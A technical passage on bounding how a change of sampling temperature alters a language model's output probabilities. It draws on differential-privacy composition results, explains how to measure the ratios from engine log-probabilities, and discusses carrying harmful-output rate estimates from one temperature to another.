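| 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.091 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.0411 | 0.00183 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.00389 | 0.000016 | 240 |
| 1.1 | 0.126 | 0.00137 | 92 |

The variance of ln p in this example is 0.315, so the second-order approximation at T = 0.9 is 0.00195 nats, about 6% too high.

A quantity confined to an interval of length R has a variance of at most R²/4, so the integral also gives the KL bound from Wu and Xu's lemma, (1/T − 1)² R²/8. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of the same form for two models at the same temperature, Δ²/(8T²), where Δ is the range of the differences between the two models' logits. They use it to argue that a fine-tuned model and its pretrained predecessor agree more closely as the temperature rises.

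A limit based on the range can be extremely loose, because a token can set the range even if the sampler hardly ever draws it. Suppose there are two tokens and the rarer has probability one in a million. At T = 0.9 the limit is 0.29 nats, but the KL divergence is about 0.0000005 nats.

### The bounded-range property

To say how far a sampled output's log-ratio can stray from the average, we need to know how much each token can contribute. A useful condition comes from Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, who studied how to report the most frequent items in a dataset without revealing any one user's records. They call a mechanism range-bounded with parameter ε if, for any two outputs u and v and any two datasets that differ in one user's data,

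Q(u) / P(u) ≤ e^ε · Q(v) / P(v)

where Q and P are the output distributions for the two datasets. The condition means that the log-ratios of all outputs fit in an interval of length ε.

Tempering has this property when Q is the tempered distribution and P the base distribution. By the sum identity, the width is the difference between the largest and smallest log-ratios at a position, which is exactly w = |1/T − 1| · R. In the three-token example at T = 0.9, w is 0.199 nats.

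Ordinary differential privacy with parameter ε allows log-ratios from −ε to ε, an interval twice as long. Durfee and Rogers prove that the exponential mechanism, which selects outputs with softmax probabilities, satisfies the narrower condition with the same parameter. The shorter interval halves the fluctuation term when many steps are combined.

### A bound that almost every output satisfies

Write L_t for the log-ratio of the token at step t, and κ(c) for the KL divergence of the next-token distributions in context c. Under tempered sampling, L_t − κ(c_t) has mean zero whatever the earlier tokens were, and its possible values fit in an interval of length w, provided that w is large enough for every context. Hoeffding's lemma says that any such variable X satisfies

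E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²w²/8)

for every λ. Applying this to the last token, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first, gives a limit of exp(nλ²w²/8) for the whole sum. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the sum of the L_t − κ(c_t) reaches β is at most exp(nλ²w²/8 − λβ). The best choice, λ = 4β/(nw²), reduces this to exp(−2β²/(nw²)), which equals δ when β = w · √(n ln(1/δ)/2). Hence, except with probability at most δ,

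ln (P_T(x) / P(x)) ≤ Σ_t κ(c_t) + w · √(n ln(1/δ)/2)

This is the form of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality that Durfee and Rogers use, in which the interval may shift from step to step as long as its length stays bounded.

For 1,000 tokens from the example, with T = 0.9 and δ = 10^−6, the first term is 1.8 nats and the second is 16.5. The total is 18.4 nats, compared with a worst case of 41. Other lengths give:

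| Tokens | Worst case | Mean | Fluctuation term | High-probability bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.18 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 1.8 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| 10,000 | 411 | 18 | 52 | 71 |
| 100,000 | 4,112 | 183 | 165 | 349 |
| 1,000,000 | 41,125 | 1,835 | 523 | 2,358 |

The mean and the worst case both grow linearly with length, but the mean is 22 times smaller. The fluctuation term grows as the square root of the length. It is larger than the mean up to about 81,000 tokens, and beyond that the bound grows almost linearly. For outputs shorter than 178 tokens, the worst case is smaller than the bound.

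*Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (Cesar and Rogers, 2020) uses a privacy definition with the same two parts, a limit on the mean log-ratio and a limit on the spread around it. The definition also requires that large deviations be no more likely than those of a normal distribution with that spread. One tempered token satisfies it with limits of w²/8 on the mean and w/2 on the spread.

In a real model the KL terms depend on the path, so an average over outputs can be misleading. In the earlier A/B example at T = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, the average log-ratio is about 9 nats, but almost no output has a log-ratio near 9. Outputs that go through A have a log-ratio of 0.49 nats, while the 1.7% that go through B have one of about 500. The bound remains correct because it sums the KL divergences along each output's own path. Replacing that sum with the overall average would make the bound invalid.

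### Composition results for exponential mechanisms

Privacy researchers have sharpened this bound in stages, mostly for cases where they know the width of each step but not its distribution. Durfee and Rogers replace each step's KL divergence with w²/2. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2020), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, find the largest KL divergence that a given width permits:

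w/(e^w − 1) − 1 − ln(w/(e^w − 1))

For small w, this is about w²/8, a quarter of the earlier figure. The next table applies the successive bounds to 1,000 tokens of the three-token example at T = 0.9 and δ = 10^−6:

| What the bound uses | Nats |
|---|---|
| Each log-ratio lies between −0.199 and 0.199 (general differential privacy) | 52.8 |
| Width 0.199, Durfee and Rogers | 36.4 |
| Width 0.199, with the KL limit of Dong and colleagues | 21.5 |
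| Width 0.199 and the exact KL divergence | 18.4 |

The general bound is higher than the true worst case of 41 nats, so the choice of composition theorem can matter more than the choice between worst-case and high-probability reasoning.

Dong and colleagues also derive the best possible bound when all the steps are fixed in advance. They show that in the worst case for a given width w, the log-ratio either rises by some amount t or falls by w − t at each step, so the total is a random walk. A larger rise is less likely, so the optimal t balances size against probability, and it is the same at every step if the widths are equal. Computing the resulting formula takes time quadratic in the number of steps. For a fixed privacy budget, it allowed roughly twice as many steps as the bound of Durfee and Rogers and four times as many as the best bound for general differential privacy. With the widths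 in the example, a normal approximation puts the best possible bound at about 19 nats.

In text generation, each next-token distribution depends on the tokens already drawn, so t can change with the position of the walk. Upward steps can be larger and less likely when the walk is behind, and smaller and safer when it is ahead. Dong and colleagues prove that this adaptivity strictly increases the failure probability δ for almost every total budget, and that the gap between adaptive and fixed choices of t disappears when the budget is close to the plain sum of the widths. They believe the gap is small and conjecture that it vanishes as the number of steps grows, but they have no strong upper bound on it. They describe the recursion for the exact adaptive optimum as intractable. The 21.5-nat bound in the table holds under adaptivity, but the 19-nat optimum isn't guaranteed to.

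Cesar and Rogers find that the order of the steps can matter when an analyst adaptively mixes bounded-range mechanisms with other private ones. This complication does not arise with a change of temperature, because every step is bounded-range.

*Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2025) derives the smallest constant ρ such that the Rényi divergence of every order α above 1 is at most αρ. For bounded-range steps, this ρ equals the largest KL divergence. The earlier value, w²/8, is nearly exact for small widths but far too large for wide ones. At w = 13.4, which corresponds to a logit range of 26.7 nats and T = 2, the exact constant is 9.8, while w²/8 gives 22.4. At the example's width of 0.199, the difference is negligible.

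Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, derive the exact trade-off for a single step. If the allowed factor is e^ε, with ε between −w and w, the smallest δ that covers every pair of distributions with width w is

δ(ε) = (e^(w/2) − e^(ε/2))² / (e^w − 1)

At ε = 0 this equals tanh(w/4), the total-variation limit in Wu and Xu's lemma. For a token with a width of 3 nats, allowing a factor of e² still requires δ = 0.16.

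Accounting software can combine many such steps by adding independent copies of a worst-case log-ratio. Ganev and colleagues explain that this log-ratio has to range from −w to w, because no single distribution pair of width w is the hardest at every ε. After more than one step, the resulting bound is looser than the optimal bound of Dong and colleagues. Ganev and colleagues add that the method generally fails when the privacy parameters depend on earlier outputs. A language model's logit range varies with context, so the method requires a width fixed in advance for every step, such as the largest across all contexts.

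### Using the whole distribution

An evaluator who can read the model's logits knows much more than the width. For λ > 0, the definition of the Rényi divergence gives

Σ_v p_T(v | c) · (p_T(v | c) / p(v | c))^λ = exp(λ · D_{1+λ}(c))

where D_{1+λ}(c) is the Rényi divergence of order 1 + λ between the tempered and base distributions in context c. Repeating the argument with this exact expression in place of Hoeffding's lemma shows that, for any λ chosen before sampling and except with probability at most δ,

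ln (P_T(x) / P(x)) ≤ Σ_t D_{1+λ}(c_t) + ln(1/δ)/λ

Dong and colleagues use the same method with the hardest distribution pair of a given width. In the example, λ = 3 gives 0.0067 nats per token, so the bound for 1,000 tokens is 6.7 + 4.6 = 11.3 nats. One output in a million actually exceeds about 10.5 nats, so the bound could be tightened by only about 0.8 nats.

This version also helps with warming, where the worst case has no limit in terms of vocabulary size and temperature alone. For T above 1, take λ = 1/(T − 1). The powers of p in the sum then cancel, so each of the V tokens contributes the same amount, and the sum is at most V. It follows that, except with probability at most δ,

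ln (P_T(x) / P(x)) ≤ (T − 1) · (n ln V + ln(1/δ))

For a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000, with T = 1.1 and δ = 10^−6, the limit is 2.6 nats, a factor of 13. The rarest tokens can gain far more, but the tokens that exceed the limit have a combined probability of at most one in a million, even after warming. Over 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 1,177 nats, which is finite even without a floor on the probabilities but too large to be of much use.

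### Is the worst case needlessly pessimistic?

Cesar and Rogers describe very general composition formulas as "overly pessimistic for certain types of private algorithms". One can make a similar objection to using the max-divergence for safety estimates, since it describes outputs that practically never occur. To test the objection, we have to turn the high-probability bound into a statement about a set S of unwanted outputs. Split S into outputs with log-ratios of at most ε and the rest. Tempering multiplies the total probability of the first group by at most e^ε, and the rest have a tempered probability of at most δ. Therefore

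P_T(S) ≤ e^ε · P(S) + δ

The objection is strong for the 1,000-token example at T = 0.9. If P(S) is one in a million, the worst-case factor of about 7 × 10^17 makes the simple bound on P_T(S) exceed 1, so it is vacuous. The high-probability bound, using the exact KL divergence and the best choice of δ, limits P_T(S) to about 5.6%. Among all sets with this base probability, the one amplified most consists of the outputs with the largest log-ratios. Its tempered probability is about 0.2%, by a normal approximation corrected for skew, which is an amplification of about 2,000. Outputs amplified by factors near 10^17 are so rare that they add almost nothing to a set of this size.

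The main difficulty is the additive δ. Even if S had a base probability of zero, the inequality would allow P_T(S) to be as large as δ. Ganev and colleagues compare privacy methods at δ = 10^−5, but a guarantee with that value cannot rule out a harm that occurs once in 10 million outputs. δ must be well below the harm probability that the evaluator wants to exclude. For a target of one in a billion, δ = 10^−10 is a reasonable choice and raises ε in the example from 18.4 to 23.2 nats. To meet the target, the high-probability bound then requires P(S) to be below about 8 × 10^−20, while the worst-case bound requires it to be below 1.4 × 10^−27. Nobody could verify either figure by counting samples.

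Reducing δ raises the bound only slightly in this example, because δ enters only through the square root of its logarithm. The high-probability bound stays below 41 nats until δ falls to about 10^−34. Reducing δ raises the bound more when the width is large. At T = 0.9, a logit range of 27 nats gives a width of 3, and the fluctuation term alone is 249 nats over 1,000 tokens at δ = 10^−6. This is still below the vocabulary bound of 1,176 nats, but a model that is confident at most steps could have a true worst case below 249. The Rényi version avoids this problem if the evaluator can calculate or bound the sum of divergences on the paths the sampler takes.

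A harmful output may also be one of the exceptions. The high-probability bound limits how much tempered probability lies above a certain log-ratio, but not what kinds of text are there. In the earlier example, a program prints "yes" only when all 100 tokens are the top token, so the behaviour coincides exactly with the most amplified output. Here the inequality gives a limit no smaller than δ, while the worst-case bound gives the behaviour's exact tempered probability.

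For short outputs, the worst-case bound can be simpler and tighter than the high-probability bound. In the example at T = 0.9 with 100 tokens, the worst-case bound multiplies a base probability of one in a million by at most 61, so P_T(S) is at most 61 in a million. The high-probability bound, computed with the exact KL divergence and the best choice of δ, is about 142 in a million. Both bounds are valid, so an evaluator can compute both and use the smaller.

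## Measuring the ratio on a real model

An evaluator who can read a model's logits can compute the exact log-ratio of any output in a single forward pass. The same logits determine both the base and tempered distributions at each position, so the evaluator doesn't need to generate text at both temperatures.

### The scoring procedure

1. Fix the prompt, including any template that the chat software wraps around it, along with both temperatures, the length limit and any cutoffs. Switch off other adjustments, such as penalties on repeated tokens.
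2. Generate an output at one of the two temperatures, or choose a text of interest.
3. Run the model over the prompt followed by the output, and read all V logits at each position where it predicts an output token.
4. At each position t, compute the logarithms of the two normalising sums, a_t = ln Σ_u exp(z_u) and b_t = ln Σ_u exp(z_u / T).
5. Compute the log-ratio of the token that occurs there, (1/T − 1) · z_v + a_t − b_t, where z_v is its logit. Add these values over the output.
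6. At each position, also record the max-divergence m(c_t). The same formula gives it, with the largest logit in place of z_v for T below 1 and the smallest for T above 1.

If the sampler applies a cutoff before the temperature, b_t covers only the tokens that pass the cutoff, while a_t still covers the whole vocabulary. An output that contains a discarded token has a log-ratio of minus infinity.

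In the three-token example (base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) at T = 0.5, suppose the output is the top token, the rarest token and the top token again. The log-ratios are 0.266, −1.526 and 0.266, so the output's log-ratio is −0.995 nats. The max-divergence is 0.266 nats at every position, for a total of 0.797 nats.

Common inference engines, the programs that run trained models, can supply the data for step 3. The open-source engine vLLM returns log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, for generated or prompt tokens, when the user sets the number requested to −1. It can also force the model to emit a predetermined sequence while still computing real log-probabilities. SGLang, another open-source engine, lets the user request any number of log-probabilities up to the vocabulary size, according to its *Sampling Parameters* documentation. Log-probabilities can replace logits in the formulas,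 with a_t = 0.

The evaluator should submit token IDs instead of text, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way and each split has its own probability. Leaving the temperature unset doesn't guarantee T = 1, because SGLang by default takes its sampling settings from a file supplied with the model. At 32 bits per value, the 152,064 logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct take about 0.6 megabytes per position, or 600 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, so it is easier to compute the sums immediately and keep only a few numbers per position.

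### What each number estimates

The log-ratio of one output is exact for that output, apart from rounding. What an average or a maximum over many outputs estimates depends on how the evaluator obtained them:

| Recorded quantity | Outputs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | Sampled at T | Estimate of D(P_T‖P) |
| Minus the average log-ratio | Sampled at T = 1 | Estimate of D(P‖P_T) |
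| Average of the summed per-position KL divergences | Sampled at T | Estimate of D(P_T‖P), usually less noisy |
| Largest log-ratio | Any | Lower bound on D_∞(P_T‖P) |
| Minus the smallest log-ratio | Any | Lower bound on D_∞(P‖P_T) |
| Sum of m(c_t) | Any one path | Sum of the largest gains available in the contexts on that path |

The third row uses the chain rule. Full logits give the exact KL divergence at each position, so the evaluator can add those values instead of the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. For 1,000 tokens of the three-token example at T = 0.9, the log-ratio of a sampled output has a mean of 1.8 nats and a standard deviation of 1.9, while the sum of the exact KL divergences is 1.8 nats for every output.

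The largest log-ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the max-divergence because the sample covers a tiny part of all possible outputs. In the same example, only about one output in a million has a log-ratio above 10.5 nats, while the worst case is 41 nats. A million samples would probably give a maximum near 10.5 nats, and ten million would raise it only slightly. For T below 1, scoring the greedy path immediately gives the 41-nat worst case, but only because every position in this example has the same distribution.

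The sum of m(c_t) along a sampled path can be lower or higher than the true worst case. In the A/B example with outputs of three tokens at T = 0.5, the sum is 0.143 nats on the path through A and 0.675 on any path through B, while the true worst case is 0.269. The sum is guaranteed to be a lower bound only on a path that takes the most amplified token at every step.

A search can raise the lower bound. Beam search extends several prefixes in parallel and keeps the best few at each step. In the A/B example, if it ranks prefixes by their accumulated log-ratio, keeping two is enough to retain the path through B until it overtakes the path through A. vLLM's beam search ranks by log-probability, so an evaluator would have to change the ranking. Any output the search finds gives a valid lower bound, but failing to find a larger ratio doesn't prove that none exists.

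### When only the largest log-probabilities are available

Some services return only the m most probable tokens at each position. The base log-probability of a reported token is still exact, but the sum Σ p^(1/T) in its tempered probability lacks the terms for the other V − m tokens. Those tokens have total base probability ρ, which is 1 minus the sum of the m reported probabilities, and none of them has a probability above p_m, the smallest reported one.

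For T below 1, the function p^(1/T) is convex, so the missing part is smallest when the missing tokens are all equally likely. For the other end, write p^(1/T) as p · p^(1/T − 1), whose second factor is at most p_m^(1/T − 1). Adding over the missing tokens gives

ρ^(1/T) · (V − m)^(1 − 1/T) ≤ missing part ≤ ρ · p_m^(1/T − 1)

For T above 1, the function is concave and the exponent 1/T − 1 is negative, so both inequalities reverse:

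ρ · p_m^(1/T − 1) ≤ missing part ≤ ρ^(1/T) · (V − m)^(1 − 1/T)

Suppose a model with 128,000 tokens reports the top 20, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and eighteen values of 0.005. Then ρ is 0.01 and p_m is 0.005, and the results are:

| T | Known part of the sum | Missing part | Log-ratio of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.670 | 0.000009 to 0.0010 | 0.179 to 0.181 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 0.14 to 35.8 | −3.39 to −0.75 |

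For cooling, twenty log-probabilities are therefore almost as good as those of the whole vocabulary. Cooling amplifies the top token most, and the service always reports that token, so the same narrow interval contains the position's max-divergence. If all 1,000 positions of an output were like this one, the total uncertainty at T = 0.7 would be about 1.5 nats.

At T = 2, the uncertainty is 2.6 nats per token, or 2,600 nats over 1,000 tokens. The max-divergence is even harder to determine because it occurs at the least likely token. That token's base probability is at most the average, ρ/(V − m), so the max-divergence is at least 4.5 nats in this example. It has no upper limit because the data are consistent with any smaller probability for that token.

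Rounding can also matter when ρ is small. A post on vLLM's user forum, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, lists twenty values, written as probabilities, that a user received at a temperature of 1.0. The first two add up to 1.00000003, so the remaining mass comes out negative. Such an error hardly matters at T = 0.7, but at T = 2 a true remainder of 10^−7 spread over 128,000 tokens would add 0.11 to the sum, which can shift every token's log-ratio by 0.1 nats.

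In the same list, the third value is about 3 × 10^−11 and the other seventeen are exactly zero. A softmax over finite logits never gives an exact zero, and such a sudden drop is unlikely to come from rounding. A filter probably removed those tokens before the engine calculated the values, so the values don't describe the base distribution.

### Log-probabilities before and after temperature

Engines differ in whether the log-probabilities they return describe the base distribution or the tempered one. Since its redesign as version 1, vLLM by default returns log-probabilities computed from the model's raw output, before temperature or penalties. A setting switches to processed values, which include temperature and any top-k or top-p cutoff. SGLang returns tempered values by default. Its *Environment Variables* lists a switch for returning pre-temperature values, which is off by default.

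Suppose an evaluator samples at temperature T, receives scaled log-probabilities and mistakes them for base values. Applying the temperature again raises p^(1/T) to the power 1/T, which gives the distribution at temperature T². The calculation then compares the distributions at T² and T instead of those at T and 1. In the three-token example at T = 0.5, this gives a max-divergence of 0.184 nats, when the true value is 0.266. Over 100 tokens, the mistake understates the worst-case probability ratio by a factor of about 3,600. At T = 2, the mistaken value is 0.289 nats and the true value is 0.657.

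The opposite mistake is to request log-probabilities at two temperatures from an engine that returns raw values. The two sets then differ only by numerical noise, so temperature appears to have no effect.

To check whether an engine returns raw or temperature-scaled log-probabilities, the evaluator sends the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 0.5, with no cutoff, and compares the log-probabilities of two candidate first tokens. The gap between the two tokens is the same at both temperatures if the values are raw, and twice as large at T = 0.5 if they are scaled.

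Scaled values are still useful once the evaluator knows what they are. With no cutoff, raising them to the power T and renormalising recovers the base distribution. They also solve the problem of the missing tail. If an engine returns the log-probability of one token v in the same context at both temperatures, then

ln Σ_u p(u)^(1/T) = (1/T) · ln p(v) − ln p_T(v)

where the right-hand side needs no other token. One pair of values thus gives the whole normalising sum, even at T = 2, where the top 20 log-probabilities left it uncertain by a factor of 14. For cooling, adding the top token's base probability is enough to calculate the position's max-divergence. For warming, the probability of the least likely token is still missing.

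### How far numerical differences move the ratio

Wu and Xu studied numerical differences that arise because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions affects the sum. That order can change with the software and with the other requests that the engine handles at the same time. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and recorded the distribution of the first generated token at T = 1.

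Their reference was the Hugging Face Transformers library running in 32-bit arithmetic. For each alternative, they divided a token's reference probability by its probability under the alternative and calculated how often a token sampled from the alternative would have a ratio far from 1:

| Alternative | Off by more than 0.05 | Off by more than 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, 16-bit FP16 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
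| vLLM, 16-bit BF16 | 11.5% | 0.23% |
| Hugging Face, weights rounded to 8 bits | 34.7% | 10.7% |
| Hugging Face, BF16 with unfused attention | 46.9% | 20.5% |

The 11.5% reflects changes in both engine and number format. The format appears to account for most of it, since BF16 within Hugging Face gave 12.8%, while vLLM in FP16 showed no deviations of that size. FP16 has three more bits of precision than BF16, so its rounding errors are about eight times smaller.

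Attention is the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens. The unfused version rounds an intermediate matrix to 16 bits, while the fused version keeps it at higher precision. When both ran in BF16, switching between them changed the top token on 8.0% of prompts. Switching vLLM between running one prompt at a time and running 50 together, also in BF16, changed the top token on 1.0%. In 32-bit arithmetic, switching attention versions changed no top tokens.

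These changes occurred where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Wu and Xu prove that the top token cannot change if its lead over the runner-up is larger than the span of the logit changes. Of the 500 prompts, 39 had a lead below 0.25, and every change caused by the five FP16 and BF16 versions with fused attention was on one of those 39. That share, 7.8%, is close to the 8.1% of positions where Khan and R found leads this small in text generated greedily by Qwen3-0.6B.

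A ratio error of 0.05 is about 0.05 nats, slightly more than the 0.041 nats that cooling to T = 0.9 adds to the top token in the three-token example. The KL divergence between the 32-bit reference and vLLM in BF16 averaged 0.0006 nats, which is a third of the divergence caused by T = 0.9 in the example and about 40 times that caused by T = 0.99. Someone who scores text in one engine at T = 1 and in another at T = 0.99 may therefore be measuring mostly rounding differences between the engines.

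Small errors also accumulate. A KL divergence of 0.0006 nats corresponds to a typical log-ratio error of about 0.035 nats per token. If errors of that size were independent at each position, the total would be about 1.1 nats over 1,000 tokens, or a factor of three in the probability ratio. This is an extrapolation, since Wu and Xu measured only first tokens after short prompts.

Computing both distributions from the same stored logits, as in the procedure above, removes much of the error, because an error in the logits affects both probabilities of a token and largely cancels in their ratio. To first order, the remaining error in the log-ratio is at most the span of the logit errors times the sum of |1/T − 1| and the total-variation distance between p and p_T. For the three-token example at T = 0.9, this sum is 0.14, so logit errors with a span of half a nat change a token's log-ratio by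 at most about 0.07 nats.

That calculation measures only the effect of temperature within one engine. If the deployed model runs in another engine, the full comparison needs a second term for the change of engine, measured at the deployment temperature. Lowering the temperature magnifies this term, because dividing the logits by T also divides their errors by T. With greedy decoding the term can be infinite, because if the two engines choose different top tokens at any step, one engine's output has probability 0 under the other.

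Setting a random seed does not remove this source of error. According to SGLang's documentation, logits can vary with the other requests in a batch even when the seed is the same, unless the user turns on deterministic inference. Deterministic inference is slower. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), it took 45% to 55% longer for Qwen3-8B with one of the available attention backends. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

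### Estimating the ratio by counting samples

An evaluator without access to log-probabilities can sample many outputs from two distributions and compare how often each output appears. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, used this method on GPT-2. They prompted the model with a database of cybersecurity incidents and asked for the most frequent type of attack, then did the same with a neighbouring database, which differs from the first in one record. They sampled 250 responses of 2, 5 and 10 tokens at temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, sorted the responses into a finite set of labels and took the largest absolute log-ratio between the two sets of label frequencies.

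The comparison is between two databases at the same temperature, so its results do not directly measure the effect of changing T. The estimated privacy loss generally fell as the temperature rose, in line with the per-token privacy budget of 2Δ/T, where Δ is the largest change in any logit. The estimation method is relevant here because the same counting could compare two temperatures.

Its weak point is the treatment of zero counts. If a label appears under one prompt and never under the other, the raw log-ratio is infinite. Yang and Zhu avoid this with Laplace smoothing, which adds a constant α to every count before computing frequencies. They don't give the value of α. With n samples from each prompt, the largest estimate that smoothing permits is

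ln ((n + α) / α)

which occurs when all n responses under one prompt have a label that never appears under the other. For n = 250 and α = 1, the limit is 5.5 nats. Yet if Δ is 1, the theoretical bound for ten tokens at T = 0.1 is 200 nats, and the experiment could not distinguish a true value of 6 from one of 200.

The choice of α also determines the estimate for rare labels. A label that appears once under one prompt and never under the other contributes 0.69 nats if α is 1 and 4.6 nats if α is 0.01. A label that appears under neither prompt contributes nothing, however different its two probabilities are. The output with the largest ratio is often one of these unseen labels.

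Smoothing could produce part of the observed decline in the ratio as temperature rises. At a low temperature, one label may account for all 250 responses under one prompt and none under the other. With α = 1, the smoothed log-ratio is then 5.5 nats. At a higher temperature the responses spread over more labels, and a label with ten responses under one prompt and none under the other gives only 2.4 nats, even if the true ratio is the same.

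GPT-2's weights are public, so none of this was necessary. Scoring the sampled responses would have given their exact log-ratios without α. Scoring also works for outputs too rare to count, and is as easy at a probability of 10^−200 as at 0.1.

### Models behind an API

For a model available only through an API, the possible measurements depend on whether the provider lets the evaluator adjust the temperature and returns log-probabilities. According to SGLang's documentation, OpenAI limits temperature to at most 2 and returns at most 20 top log-probabilities per position, while SGLang imposes neither limit. With 20 log-probabilities, the bounds above are tight for cooling and very loose for warming. Some models may not support these features even if the API does, so the evaluator has to check the provider's documentation for the exact model.

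It is also worth checking that the temperature setting has an effect. Suppose a prompt makes the model answer with one of two single-token words, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the more likely word should appear 84% of the time. Two hundred requests at each temperature are usually enough to detect that difference, even if the API returns no log-probabilities. These samples cannot show how temperature affects an answer too rare to appear in either set.

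## Carrying a safety estimate from one temperature to another

Suppose an evaluator has estimated P(S), the probability that a model at T = 1 gives some harmful kind of output, and the operator will run the model at another temperature. If no token can gain more than d nats in any context, the inequality for sets gives, for outputs of up to n tokens,

P_T(S) ≤ exp(n · d) · P(S)

The right side reaches 1 when n · d equals ln(1/P(S)). The bound therefore becomes vacuous at a length of

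n* = ln(1/P(S)) / d

For a harm probability of one in a million, the numerator is 13.8 nats. In the three-token example (base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), d is 0.266 nats at T = 0.5 and 0.041 at T = 0.9, so the bound is vacuous from 52 tokens in the first case and from 336 in the second. The table gives n*, rounded to the nearest token, for other cases:

| Source of the per-token bound | Nats per token | P(S) = 10^−3 | P(S) = 10^−6 | P(S) = 10^−9 |
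|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token at 99% or more in every context, any T below 1 | 0.010 | 687 | 1,375 | 2,062 |
| Three-token example, T = 0.9 | 0.041 | 168 | 336 | 504 |
| Three-token example, T = 0.5 | 0.266 | 26 | 52 | 78 |
| Three-token example, T = 2 | 0.658 | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, T = 0.9 | 1.18 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, T = 0.7 | 3.53 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

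If the harm is ten times rarer, the usable length grows by only ln(10)/d tokens, which is 56 tokens at d = 0.041 nats and fewer than nine at d = 0.266. An evaluator usually wants P_T(S) to stay below some tolerance τ well under 1, which shortens the usable length to ln(τ/P(S))/d. With an estimate of 10^−9 and a tolerance of 10^−6, the usable length is 168 tokens in the example at T = 0.9.

The formula also shows how close to 1 the temperature has to stay. For 1,000 tokens and a harm probability of one in a million, the vocabulary bound is below 1 only if T is above 0.9988. In the three-token example, T can go down to about 0.965.

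These figures treat P(S) as exact, but an evaluator who counts samples can only put an upper confidence limit on it. If the true probability of a harmful output were q, N samples would all be harmless with probability (1 − q)^N. Setting this to 2.5% for N = 1,000 gives an upper limit of 0.37% for q, which corresponds to −ln q = 5.6 nats. A test that finds no harmful outputs in 1,000 samples therefore supports carrying the estimate to T = 0.9 for at most 136 tokens in the example, and to T = 0.5 for at most 21.

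### What a vacuous bound leaves open

The bound allows for the most amplified outputs, and S may contain none of them, so a vacuous bound doesn't show that the harm has become likely.

Suppose the harmful outputs in the three-token example are those that begin with the rarest token six times in a row. Their base probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. For outputs of 100 tokens at T = 0.5, the bound on P_T(S) is about 300,000, which is useless. The true probability is 0.0217^6, or about 10^−10, so lowering the temperature makes this harm roughly 10,000 times rarer.

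Other unwanted outputs become more common as the temperature falls. For example, the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested got stuck in repetitive loops most under greedy decoding. The bound depends only on the model and the length, so an evaluator needs evidence about a particular harm to know whether it will be more or less common at another temperature.

### One prompt at two temperatures

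In a small example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) measured a harm rate at two temperatures. They sampled one model's answers to one fixed prompt and labelled each as harmful or harmless. They found no harmful answers at T = 0.7 and four at T = 1.0. For each temperature, they computed a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval, which takes exact limits from the binomial distribution.

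The width of such an interval depends on the number of samples, N. For large N, the interval runs from 0 to about 5.3/N if no answers are harmful, and from about 0.67/N to 12.6/N if four are. With 1,000 samples at each temperature, the intervals would be 0 to 0.53% and 0.07% to 1.26%, which overlap. If the samples were equally large and temperature made no difference, all four harmful answers would still fall in the T = 1.0 sample one time in 16. The example shows how a test at one temperature can miss a harm that appears at another, but four events are weak evidence that the rates differ.

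Two further experiments by Nazeri and colleagues cover five temperatures. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta, with answers of up to 128 tokens. One prompt asked for ways to rob a bank and the other for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. An answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a fixed list, which is a crude test. With a top-k cutoff of 20 tokens, the harmful shares and their 95% intervals were:

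| T | Bank prompt | Wi-Fi prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 (0 to 8.6%) | 0 (0 to 6.2%) |
| 0.4 | 0 (0 to 8.0%) | 0 (0 to 6.1%) |
| 0.6 | 0 (0 to 7.7%) | 0 (0 to 6.4%) |
| 0.8 | 2.2% (0.06% to 11.7%) | 0 (0 to 6.8%) |
| 1.0 | 2.5% (0.06% to 13.1%) | 10% (2.7% to 23.5%) |

The intervals imply samples of 40 to 58 answers per setting. On the bank prompt, that means one harmful answer at T = 0.8 and one at T = 1.0, too few to show a trend. The Wi-Fi prompt gives better evidence, with four harmful answers out of 40 at T = 1.0 and none out of about 220 at the lower temperatures combined. If temperature had no effect, all four would come from the T = 1.0 group about once in 2,100 trials.

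The worst-case bound adds nothing to these measurements. With 20 surviving tokens at each position, cooling from T = 1.0 to T = 0.8 can raise log-probability by at most 0.2 × ln 20, or 0.6 nats, per token. The upper limit for the Wi-Fi prompt at T = 1.0 is 23.5%, which reaches 100% after an increase of 1.4 nats, so the transferred bound is vacuous from the third token. About 50 answers sampled directly at T = 0.8 give an upper limit of 6.8% for the whole answer.

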